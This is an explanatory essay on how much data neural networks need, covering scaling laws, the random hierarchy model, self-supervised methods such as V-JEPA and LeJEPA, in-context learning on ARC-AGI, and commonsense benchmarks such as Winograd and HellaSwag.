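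In one task, the network had to recover a signal of 32 numbers from a blurred, noisy copy. The Wiener filter, a formula from the 1940s, gives the best possible answer if the user knows the statistics of the signal, the blur and the noise. In another task, the network had to find the radius and centre of a blurred, noisy disk in a greyscale picture. The comparison method was Pointflow, which moves points along the changes in brightness until they trace the disk's edge.

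| Training examples | Signal: one linear layer | Signal: three convolutional layers | Disk: VGG, a well-known image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.20 | 20.4 | 1,748 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 4.91 | 215 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 2.17 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 0.42 |
| Hand-built method, no training | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.66 |

The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better. On the signals, the simplest network, a single linear layer, did best throughout. The ideal solution is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the extra layers only added wrong rules that had to be eliminated using the data. Even with 10,000 examples, the deeper network did slightly worse than the linear layer did with 1,000.

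On the disks, VGG overtook Pointflow somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 pictures. Dagès and colleagues also tried networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. When they kept the earlier weights fixed and trained only the last layers, the networks' errors still ranged from 40 to 826 after 100,000 pictures. Retraining all the weights helped when there were few pictures, but with 100 pictures the best of these networks still had an error of 66, a hundred times Pointflow's, so earlier training evidently has to suit the new task.

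An extended version, *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples for estimation* (2025), added the task of detecting and locating a line among random dots. Classification took thousands of examples rather than tens of thousands. These comparisons favour the hand-built methods, because the researchers made the data to fit a known mathematical description, and nobody has a comparable description of everyday objects such as cups. But the comparisons do show roughly how many more examples a network needs when such knowledge is left out, even for a task as simple as measuring a circle.

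### How many labelled examples does layered data need?

Real pictures have more structure than convolution alone captures. Edges make up a handle, and a handle and a bowl make up a cup. Cagnetta and colleagues built this kind of hierarchy into an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, for which they could work out how many examples a deep network needs. A class label generates a short row of s high-level features. Each of these generates s lower-level features, and so on through L levels, so the final input has s^L symbols. At every level, each feature can be written in m interchangeable ways, called synonyms. The network has to work out the class from the bottom row of symbols.

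Take eight classes, with s = 2, L = 3, m = 8 and eight symbols to choose from. The input is a row of eight symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible rows. In smaller cases of this kind, two-layer networks had to train on a large fraction of all the possible inputs. Deep networks needed only about

P* = n_c × m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Adding a level doubles the row to 16 symbols and raises the number of possible rows to about 280 trillion, but P* only rises to 32,768.

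The formula comes from comparing a signal with random noise. A network can start by detecting that some groups of s neighbouring symbols are more common in one class than in another. Groups that are synonyms have the same frequencies in every class, so the network can use these frequencies to identify which groups to treat as the same. If each level has v possible features, there are mv possible groups at the bottom.

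1. Within a class, there are m^L routes from the label down to a group in a given position. Each group gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. The rules are random, so this number varies by roughly its square root, and groups with different meanings differ in frequency by a relative amount of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). This is the signal.
2. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c mv) belong to a given class and show a given group in that position. Counts of this size fluctuate by chance by a relative amount of about 1/√(P/(n_c mv)). This is the noise.
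3. The network can detect the signal once the noise is no larger. Setting the two equal gives P = n_c m^L.

Each extra level between the label and the symbols weakens the signal by a factor of √m, and so multiplies the number of labelled examples needed by m. Once the network treats synonyms alike, each group of s symbols acts as a single symbol, and the problem becomes much smaller. But depth alone isn't enough. Under rules where no small group of symbols gave any clue to the class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Networks seem to depend on local clues, which probably also explains why a saucer can mislead them.

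The rules in this model are all equally common. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some rules much rarer than others and assumes that a network learns a rule once the training data makes the rule's effect detectable. The network then learns common rules first and rare ones much later, so its error falls gradually instead of dropping all at once.

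It is unclear how closely this matches photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that a network needs 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is about what modern networks do need. But they chose L = 3 and an m between 5 and 15 as reasonable values, without measuring either. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still describes the formula as a conjecture supported by numerical results and heuristic arguments. P* is also not a lower limit for every learner. Cagnetta and colleagues show that adding a step that explicitly groups similar patterns could reduce the number by a factor of √n_c, but they leave open whether ordinary training can match that.

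### Would a big enough network need less data?

Larger networks usually learn more from each example. This has led some people to suggest that networks need so much data only because they are smaller than brains. Dwarkesh Patel answers with an argument from scaling laws, formulas that give a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known one comes from language models, for which the next token of the text plays the part of the label. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted

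L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not trained on, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The law is usually called Chinchilla, after a model with 70 billion weights that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

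In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

To find out how much data size alone can save, start from a model that makes the best use of its computation.

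1. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With that product fixed, making the network 1% larger means using 1% less data. This lowers the size term by about α% and raises the data term by about β%. At the best mix the two changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term disappears. The loss stays the same if the data term takes up the whole amount. With D′ for the new number of tokens, B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
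4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

E, A and B have dropped out, and only the exponents matter.

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by an infinitely large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

Limited network size accounts for roughly half of the loss that more resources could remove. An infinitely large network removes that half, so the loss from limited data can double without raising the total. This means the network can reach the same loss with about seven times less text. Patel's figure is about ten times less, which is close enough for the argument.

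Enlarging a network reduces the data it needs, but with diminishing returns. With the corrected constants, a network ten times larger needs 3.5 times less data, and one a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less. Patel puts the largest current models at about 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse counts as one weight, matching the brain's size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about four. An infinitely large version of Chinchilla would still need nearly 200 billion tokens, about a thousand times what a person hears and reads by age eighteen. Unless the formula is badly wrong, size alone can't explain why people need so much less data than a network of this kind.

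Reinforcement learning shows some sign of the same diminishing returns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights as they learned to solve mathematics problems. Larger models needed fewer problems across the whole range, but the improvement became much smaller beyond 32 billion weights.

Larger networks have benefits that more data can't replace. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss of a network with N parameters can't fall below E + A/N^α, even with unlimited data, and this limit is lower for larger networks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) links this advantage to rare tasks, which larger networks retain better.

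### How far to trust the infinite network

The corrected answer of seven looks precise, because moving either exponent by its standard error of 0.02 only changes it to between 6.6 and 7.8. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that Chinchilla's practical advice, to increase weights and tokens at about the same rate, still holds when the analysis is changed. But that advice concerns models fairly similar to those the researchers trained, and nobody has trained anything close to an infinite network.

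Predictions far outside the data can be badly wrong. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit this same formula to four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu's team had reconstructed. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard method misses the best fit, but on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

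The data saving depends heavily on β, so Patel goes too far in writing that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. When the two exponents are equal, the saving is a factor of 2^(1/β), which would be about 1,000 if both were 0.1. With exponents that small, each improvement would take far more data, but model size would be a much better substitute for data than it is under the Chinchilla constants.

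*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of what sets the data exponent, applying a similar comparison of signal and noise to real text. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−q). With P training tokens, chance fluctuations are about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect links up to a distance of about P^(1/(2q)). The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as n^(−p) with n tokens of usable context, so the loss shrinks as P^(−p/(2q)). From the text alone, the researchers predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the small language models they trained came close to both.

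If the exponent for size were also 0.141, an infinite network would need about 140 times less data. That calculation is only illustrative, because the theory doesn't give an exponent for size and its curves were fitted differently from Chinchilla's. The theory was also tested only on links between tokens up to a few tens of tokens apart. The researchers suggest that another kind of network or learning method might have a larger exponent, since convolutional networks already learn one artificial language from less data than transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

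The way the Chinchilla formula adds its terms may also be wrong. It doesn't account for overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a term that grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. It also counts the examples a network processes separately from the distinct examples in its dataset, which the Chinchilla formula treats as the same number. The revised formula made the most accurate predictions in 16 of 18 tests on larger training runs or datasets. Under this formula, an infinitely large network trained on a finite dataset learns nothing useful, and every dataset has a best network size. For 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 weights.

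*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found evidence to the contrary. Its standard recipe overfit when the network grew too large, but with regularization (methods that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely) tuned for each size, the loss kept falling as the network grew. The best recipe, which also combined several networks, reached a loss that the standard recipe would have needed about five times as much data to match. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of training steps, rather than the supply of new text, may be what limits pretraining. If so, reusing text could help more than the Chinchilla formula implies.

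Bryant and Liu note that any such fit holds only for one family of networks, one kind of data and one training recipe. The infinite-size argument is therefore good evidence against relying on size alone while leaving everything else as it was in 2022. It is much weaker evidence about what a large network could learn from little data if it were designed to do so, because the Chinchilla team was trying to save computation rather than data.

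## How does a network learn from unlabelled data?

LeCun's main argument for learning from unlabelled data is that a network gets far more feedback from predicting hidden content than from predicting labels. He also concluded that networks trained this way can be larger: "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be" (Synced, 2019).

However, much of the extra feedback is noise, and an error on a random value changes the weights in a random direction. These changes average out over many examples, but until then they can obscure the useful ones. The choice of training method matters because it determines which errors affect the weights.

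### Predicting the next token

Language models learn to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all tokens before t)

Suppose the text is "The cup fell off the table". If the network gave "table" a probability of 1/8, that token adds 3 bits to the sum, whereas a probability of 1/2 would add 1 bit. (Programs normally use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) A page of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 predictions in one pass, because each token serves once as the answer and then as context for the tokens after it.

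This loss handles uncertainty well. If "table" comes next half the time and "shelf" the other half, a network that gives each a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 1 bit. A network that gives "table" 0.9 and "shelf" 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits when "table" comes next and 3.3 bits when "shelf" does, or 1.7 on average. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency, and the network never has to produce a blend of a table and a shelf. Text also contains less noise than video, because a writer who mentions a falling cup normally leaves out the grain of the wood.

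### Filling in missing pixels

A masked autoencoder is a network that fills in missing parts of pictures. The training program cuts a picture into square patches, hides most of them and compares the network's guesses with the original. With M hidden values, the loss is

L = (1/M) × Σ (predicted value − true value)²

A patch of video often looks almost the same a moment earlier, so a network could fill in hidden patches well just by copying from earlier frames. A method called VideoMAE prevents this by hiding the same areas in every frame, which can cover up to 95% of the clip (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026, *LeVJEPA*).

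A harder problem is that a scene can continue in several ways. For example, a white cup wobbling on its rim in front of a dark wall might be equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the cup falls that way and 0 if it doesn't. Predicting either 1 or 0 gives an average squared error of 0.5, but predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The network therefore lowers its loss by drawing a faint grey cup on each side, even though the real cup never falls both ways. LeCun described such fuzzy predictions in a 2017 lecture, according to Vodrahalli's notes, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI* (2017).

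A language model avoids this kind of blur by giving every possible token its own probability. That won't work for pictures, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colours and 256 levels of brightness for each, has about 10^1850 possible versions. LeCun (2024) wrote in the slides for *Objective-Driven AI* that "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities", meaning data built from a finite list of units, and LeCun (2025) repeated the line. This is too strong as a claim about generating pictures, since video generators now produce sharp clips by picking one possible future at random, but it is easier to defend as a claim about which kind of training gives the most useful representations.

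LeCun also holds that predicting pixels wastes a network's capacity. Suppose a cup's handle covers 1% of the hidden area, and a network that leaves it out gets each of those pixels wrong by 50 levels of brightness. That adds 0.01 × 50² = 25 to the average squared error. A patterned tablecloth covers half of the hidden area, and if the network fills it with one flat colour, each pixel is wrong by 20 levels, which adds 0.5 × 20² = 200. Learning enough of the pattern to remove an eighth of the tablecloth's error would reduce the average as much as learning that cups have handles.

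### Matching views of the same picture

Contrastive learning doesn't reconstruct anything. The program makes two altered versions, or views, of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a representation, which is a list of numbers. Training makes the representations of two views of the same photograph more alike and those of different photographs less alike. For view i, whose partner is i′, the loss is

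L = −log [ exp(s(i, i′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s measures how similar two representations are, up to a maximum of 1. The sum covers the partner and the views of other photographs, and τ determines how heavily small differences count. With one partner, three other photographs and τ = 0.2, if the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for each of the others, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the network gave every photograph the same representation, the fraction would be 1/4 and the loss would be 1.39.

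The method works best with many photographs to compare, but the computation required grows quickly. A batch of 4,096 photographs contains about 8.4 million pairs, and doubling the batch roughly quadruples that number. The method also treats two photographs of nearly identical cups as different, so training pushes their representations apart. The choice of alterations determines what the network learns to ignore. If the program keeps changing the colours, the representation tends to lose colour, which makes it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones.

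### Predicting representations

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of the hidden part and never its pixels. V-JEPA is Meta's version for video. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trained it as follows:

1. The program cuts a clip of about three seconds (16 frames) into 1,568 blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep.
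2. It hides about 90% of them, in large areas that stay hidden for the whole clip.
3. The encoder, E, turns the visible blocks, x, into representations.
4. The predictor, P, is a narrower network. It receives these representations and the positions, Δ, of the hidden blocks, y, and predicts a representation for each hidden block.
5. A target encoder, Ē, processes the whole clip and supplies the representations that the predictor should have produced.

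Training then minimises the sum of the absolute differences:

‖P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

If the target for a block is (1.0, 0.1) and the prediction is (0.8, −0.2), the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Real representations are much longer. The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient", which means training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only E and P. The target encoder's weights slowly follow the encoder's through a moving average. After each step, they become m times their old values plus (1 − m) times the encoder's. With m = 0.999, each step closes a thousandth of the gap between the two sets of weights.

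Unlike pixels, a representation can leave out details that can't be predicted. If the visible part of a clip gives no clue to the tablecloth's pattern, the loss is lower when the representation omits it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which also tested V-JEPA on impossible events, describes the result as a representation that keeps predictable information and discards low-level detail. But some unpredictable details are important. Nobody can predict which way the wobbling cup will fall, so the loss would also be lower if the representation left out the direction, even though anyone who wants to catch the cup needs to know it. If the representation keeps the direction, V-JEPA still makes a single prediction that has to cover both outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026), a variant with a similar name, instead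 predicts a probability distribution over future representations.

Bardes and colleagues compared predicting pixels with predicting representations by training the same network separately on each task, with the same two million videos and the same number of steps.

| Test | Pixels (% correct) | Representations (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions in video (Kinetics-400) | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Kinds of motion in video (Something-Something-v2) | 66.0 | 66.2 |
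| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Human actions, after retraining all the weights | 85.4 | 85.6 |

For the first three rows, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Predicting representations was clearly better on human actions but made almost no difference on motion, where a model of how things move ought to help most. The gap on human actions also nearly vanished when all the weights could change. So pixel prediction apparently wastes less than LeCun argues, at least at this size. V-JEPA did train about twice as fast as large pixel-based models, and it reached its results after processing 270 million clips, compared with 410 million for VideoMAE.

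V-JEPA also does less forecasting than its name implies. Normally, the encoder sees some blocks from throughout the clip, and the predictor fills in areas that stay hidden for its whole length. When the researchers showed the encoder only blocks from the first six of the 16 frames, so that the network had to predict what came later, accuracy at recognising human actions fell from 72.9% to 61.3%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the encoder had less input.

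### Collapse and how to prevent it

A network that produces its own targets can reduce its loss to zero without learning anything. For example, if the encoder gives every clip the representation (0, 0), the predictor can output (0, 0) too. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the representations have hundreds of numbers but vary in only a few independent ways. Collapse doesn't reduce the loss in next-token or pixel prediction, because the network can't change the text or pixels it has to predict. Contrastive learning penalises collapse by comparing different photographs.

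V-JEPA relies on a stop-gradient, a slowly changing target encoder and a predictor to avoid learning a constant representation. Bardes and colleagues adapt an earlier argument for why this works. Under an absolute-difference loss, the best prediction is the median of the targets consistent with the encoder's output, and the remaining loss is the targets' typical distance from that median. Because the targets are treated as fixed, the encoder can reduce this distance only by passing on more information about the clip. The argument assumes that the predictor is always close to its best, which is easier when the target encoder changes slowly. It does not guarantee that training will avoid a constant representation, which would still have zero loss.

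In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. When they removed both the predictor and the separate target network from a conventional design, accuracy fell to chance level. An earlier alternative, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary across the batch and discourages different numbers from varying together. This rules out a constant representation, but because VICReg controls only variances and correlations, it still allows oddly shaped sets of representations.

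LeJEPA, published in November 2025, specifies the whole shape. It requires the representations to form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any stretched cloud there is some task on which a simple classifier does worse than it would with a round one. A round cloud is therefore the safest choice if nobody knows what the representations will be used for. The loss has two parts:

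L = (1 − λ) × (distance between views of the same picture) + λ × SIGReg

The distance term compares eight views, two large and six small, with the average representation of the large ones. SIGReg, the regulariser, works in three steps:

1. Pick about a thousand random directions and project every representation in the batch onto each of them. In each direction, every picture now has a single number, z.
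2. For each direction, calculate the average of e^(itz) over the batch for 17 values of t. For a standard bell curve the average would be e^(−t²/2). The penalty is the squared difference, weighted and added up over t.
3. Average the penalties over all directions, and pick new directions at the next training step.

If the network has collapsed and every z is 0, the average is 1 for every t. At t = 1 it should be 0.61, so the penalty is large. Cramér and Wold proved that a cloud of points has the right shape if its projections in every direction have the right shape. LeJEPA needs no stop-gradient or target encoder, takes about 50 lines of code, and has one main setting to choose, λ. Its training loss also tracks how well the network does on later tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, so researchers can compare versions without labels.

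The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch, and even 90% of those confined to 32 dimensions. In a collapsed batch, the spread differs between directions, and for 48 dimensions out of 64 its variance across directions is about 0.010. But with 256 representations, chance alone produces a variance of 2/256, or about 0.008, so the collapse is hard to detect. Testing more directions doesn't help. With 1,024 representations, the chance variance falls to 0.002, and the test detected the 48-dimensional batches.

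Das and Chaudhari also argue that a round cloud is the wrong target. LeJEPA's distance term is lowest when ambiguous photographs, whose views disagree, have shorter representations than clear ones. In a round Gaussian cloud, however, a representation's length is independent of its direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls lengths and angles separately. They also list ImageNet results for the main methods, measured with a simple classifier on frozen representations.

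| Method | What it learns from | What prevents collapse | Weights (millions) | Passes through the photographs | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Matching views | Comparison with other photographs | 86 | 300 | 76.7 |
| MAE | Hidden pixels | Fixed targets | 304 | 1,600 | 75.1 |
| I-JEPA | Representations of hidden areas | Slow target encoder | 632 | 300 | 79.3 |
| iBOT | Matching views and hidden patches | Slow target encoder | 86 | 400 | 79.8 |
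| LeJEPA | Matching views | SIGReg | 304 | 100 | 75.6 |
| PolarReg | Matching views | Control of lengths and angles | 304 | 400 | 78.8 |

The networks differ in size and training time, so small gaps between scores mean little, and testing with frozen representations puts MAE at a disadvantage. Still, iBOT has the best score, even though it is an older method with one of the smallest networks and uses the safeguards that LeJEPA was meant to replace. LeJEPA makes training simpler and easier to understand, but it hasn't clearly improved the representations.

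The simplification saves a lot of computation on video. Kuhn and colleagues used SIGReg to train a video network, LeVJEPA, which matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. Randomly discarding 95% of each clip's patches reduced computation and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 33.9% to 47.6%. LeVJEPA learns by matching differently cropped views of the same few seconds of video. It doesn't have to predict what happens next, which is the task that was supposed to teach a network how the world works.

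### How much labelling does pretraining save?

The clearest comparison with training from scratch dates from 2020, when Ting Chen, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google used ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With labels for only 1% of the photographs, about 13 per class, an ordinary network trained from scratch classified 25% of new photographs correctly. Contrastive pretraining on all the photographs, after which a larger network labelled the rest for a smaller one, raised this to 74%. With labels for 10%, the smaller network slightly outdid one trained in the usual way on all the labels. The method therefore needed at most a tenth of the labels to match ordinary training, but the pretraining still used all 1.3 million photographs, many times over.

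Many experiments have confirmed that pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels a network needs. This doesn't mean the network needs less data in total, though people often confuse the two claims. Developers have mostly used the freedom from labels to collect far more data. LeCun and Misra, for example, report pretraining one network on a billion random images. This is sensible if labels are expensive and images are free, but it doesn't bring networks any closer to learning from as little data as a child does.

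More recent results show that the number of labels pretraining saves depends on the task. Balestriero and LeCun pretrained a network with 304 million weights on ImageNet, then trained a simple classifier on eight other collections of pictures. It averaged 30% correct with one label per class, 61% with ten and 79% with all the labels. On CIFAR-10, ten labels per class, or 100 in total, were enough for 85%. Cagnetta and colleagues had estimated that a network starting from scratch needs at least 1,000 examples to learn this task. But the classifier did much worse at telling car models apart, with 22% correct from ten labels per model and 57% from all the labels. Pretraining had presumably captured the differences between broad categories, such as cars and frogs, better than those between similar cars.

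V-JEPA recognised 80.6% of human actions in video when its classifier had about 287 labelled clips per action, and 68.2% when it had about 29. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, fell from 67.8% to 37.0%. The smaller set had fewer than 12,000 labelled clips in total, but V-JEPA had already trained on two million unlabelled ones. These included the clips that the labelled examples came from, so the task was easier than it would have been with an unfamiliar kind of video.

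### When unlabelled data reduces the total

A few experiments have found that networks can learn from less data in total. Balestriero and LeCun pretrained small networks on galaxy images, and the networks classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, two leading models pretrained on natural images. Das and Chaudhari give the size of the galaxy training set as about 16,000 images, whereas DINOv2 was trained on 142 million. A small set of unlabelled images of the relevant subject can evidently be more useful than a much larger general set, though galaxies are an unusually narrow subject.

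Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, tested a much simpler kind of unsupervised learning, inspired by theories of the brain. Each layer of their network applies fixed edge detectors and keeps the combinations of features that vary most from picture to picture. This requires no labels or backpropagation. The researchers then trained the network on labelled photographs in the usual way and compared it with an identical network that had skipped the unsupervised stage.

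One measure was how well the networks' internal activity could predict brain scans of people looking at pictures. The unsupervised stage helped a great deal when there were 1,000 training photographs, one from each ImageNet category, but made no noticeable difference with 10,000, perhaps because that many labels were enough to teach the network the same features.

The results on classification were more favourable. Passi and colleagues tried between 10 and 100 categories, with 10 to 100 photographs of each. The network with the unsupervised stage did better in every case, though its advantage was smaller when there were many categories. Both networks used the same photographs, so the unsupervised stage helped the network get more out of the same data. In another test, the unsupervised stage used 10,000 extra photographs, and the network still needed fewer training examples in total, even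 counting these. This is modest evidence that learning without labels can improve sample efficiency, but it comes from small experiments, and the brain-scan result suggests that some of the benefit disappears as the amount of data grows.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A pretrained language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "cup: kitchen, pillow: bedroom, towel:", it will probably continue with "bathroom". Web pages contain many lists, tables and worked exercises, and a network that infers the pattern from the first entries will give the later ones a higher probability. Next-token prediction therefore rewards learning from examples, at least for patterns that are common in text.

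The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test whether this extends to unfamiliar patterns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles assume only basic knowledge, for instance about objects, that children typically acquire before the age of four. The best models now solve nearly all of them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores, as of November 2026, of 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and 98.5% and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The organisers publish 400 training puzzles, so developers can prepare a model for the format, but the model still has to work out each new rule from a handful of examples.

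The games of ARC-AGI-3 require a different skill: finding useful examples without help. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two sets of puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. The leading models can do both. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. If only the actions within the game count as data, it was more sample-efficient than people.

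That count leaves out pretraining. CompressARC, a system described by ARC Prize (2025), uses no pretraining or outside data and trains a new network for each puzzle on only that puzzle. It solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is far smaller than GPT-6.2, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. But no system without pretraining has come close to the leading models on these puzzles, which suggests that learning from three examples in a prompt depends heavily on the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

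## Has training on text and images given models common sense?

For decades, many researchers thought that no machine could learn common sense from text, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows. A novelist may mention that a cup fell, but won't add that it fell downwards. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 partly for this reason, and his staff spent decades entering everyday facts by hand. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme reported that "murdered" appeared several times as often as "blinked" in a very large collection of web text. A program that used word counts to estimate how often things happen would therefore rate murder as more common than blinking.

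In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun illustrated the argument with an object on a table, which moves when somebody pushes the table. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were answering questions about this example correctly, although his explanation was by then on the internet for them to train on.

People who disagreed accepted that writers leave out obvious facts, but pointed out that what they do write depends on those facts. After "The cup fell off the table", a text is much more likely to continue with "and broke" than with "and floated away". A network that gets such probabilities right in enough different situations must have learned something that serves the same purpose as knowing that objects fall and cups can break. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example in 2023 of a detective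 novel, where a reader must have followed the plot to predict the name that comes after "the murderer is" on the last page.

Sutskever's argument gives good reason to think that common sense would lower a language model's loss. But training may not produce common sense, because learning shallower patterns can lower the loss nearly as much, just as a model can appear to recognise cups by detecting saucers. Researchers therefore needed tests that models could not pass using shallow patterns alone.

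### Testing common sense in words

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, who used a sentence of this kind in 1972. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammatically, "it" could refer to either the trophy or the suitcase. To tell that it means the trophy, a reader has to know that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. A program that ignores this word gives the same answer both times and so gets only one right.

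A language model can take this test without special training. The tester writes the sentence twice, replacing "it" with "the trophy" in one version and "the suitcase" in the other, and the model calculates how probable each version is. If the trophy version averages 3.1 bits per token and the suitcase version 3.4, the trophy version is more probable and counts as the model's answer.

Later tests contain many more questions. WinoGrande has about 44,000 sentences like Levesque's. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday situation. In PIQA (Physical IQA), it has to choose between two ways of reaching a practical goal. One question is about lifting an egg yolk with a plastic bottle, which works if the cook squeezes the bottle and then lets go, but not if the cook keeps pushing.

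| Test | People (% correct) | Best early system | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 92 | 58 (2016) | 89 | – |
| WinoGrande | 94 | 79 (2019) | 78 | 87.5 |
| HellaSwag | over 95 | under 48 (2019) | 79 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | 95 | 77 (2020) | 83 | – |

The 58% comes from a contest with closely related pronoun questions, on which random guessing would have scored 45%. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are OpenAI's own, from tests with a few worked examples in the prompt.

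Developers have largely stopped reporting these tests for their best models because there is little room for improvement. Even much smaller models now come close to the human scores. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested models specialised for choosing between options, using 200 questions each from HellaSwag and a similar test called CommonsenseQA. The best scores were 93.5% on HellaSwag and 91% on CommonsenseQA. Size still matters among smaller models. In one family, the HellaSwag score rose from 54% with 0.8 billion weights to 91.5% with 27 billion.

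### Why people doubted the scores

One worry was that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data and found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in it. But GPT-3 scored only about three points lower on the schemas the check had not flagged, so having seen some of them can't have accounted for much of its result.

Cues in the wording were a bigger problem. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," a program can work out that "they" means the lions simply because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. WinoGrande's designers filtered out items that a simple classifier could answer from such associations. HellaSwag has a different flaw. A language model wrote its wrong endings, and some are ungrammatical or misleading. Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found that more than 65% of models' answers stayed the same when meaningless Latin filler replaced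 the question. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Chizhov's team published a cleaned version, GoldenSwag, which keeps only about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 questions.

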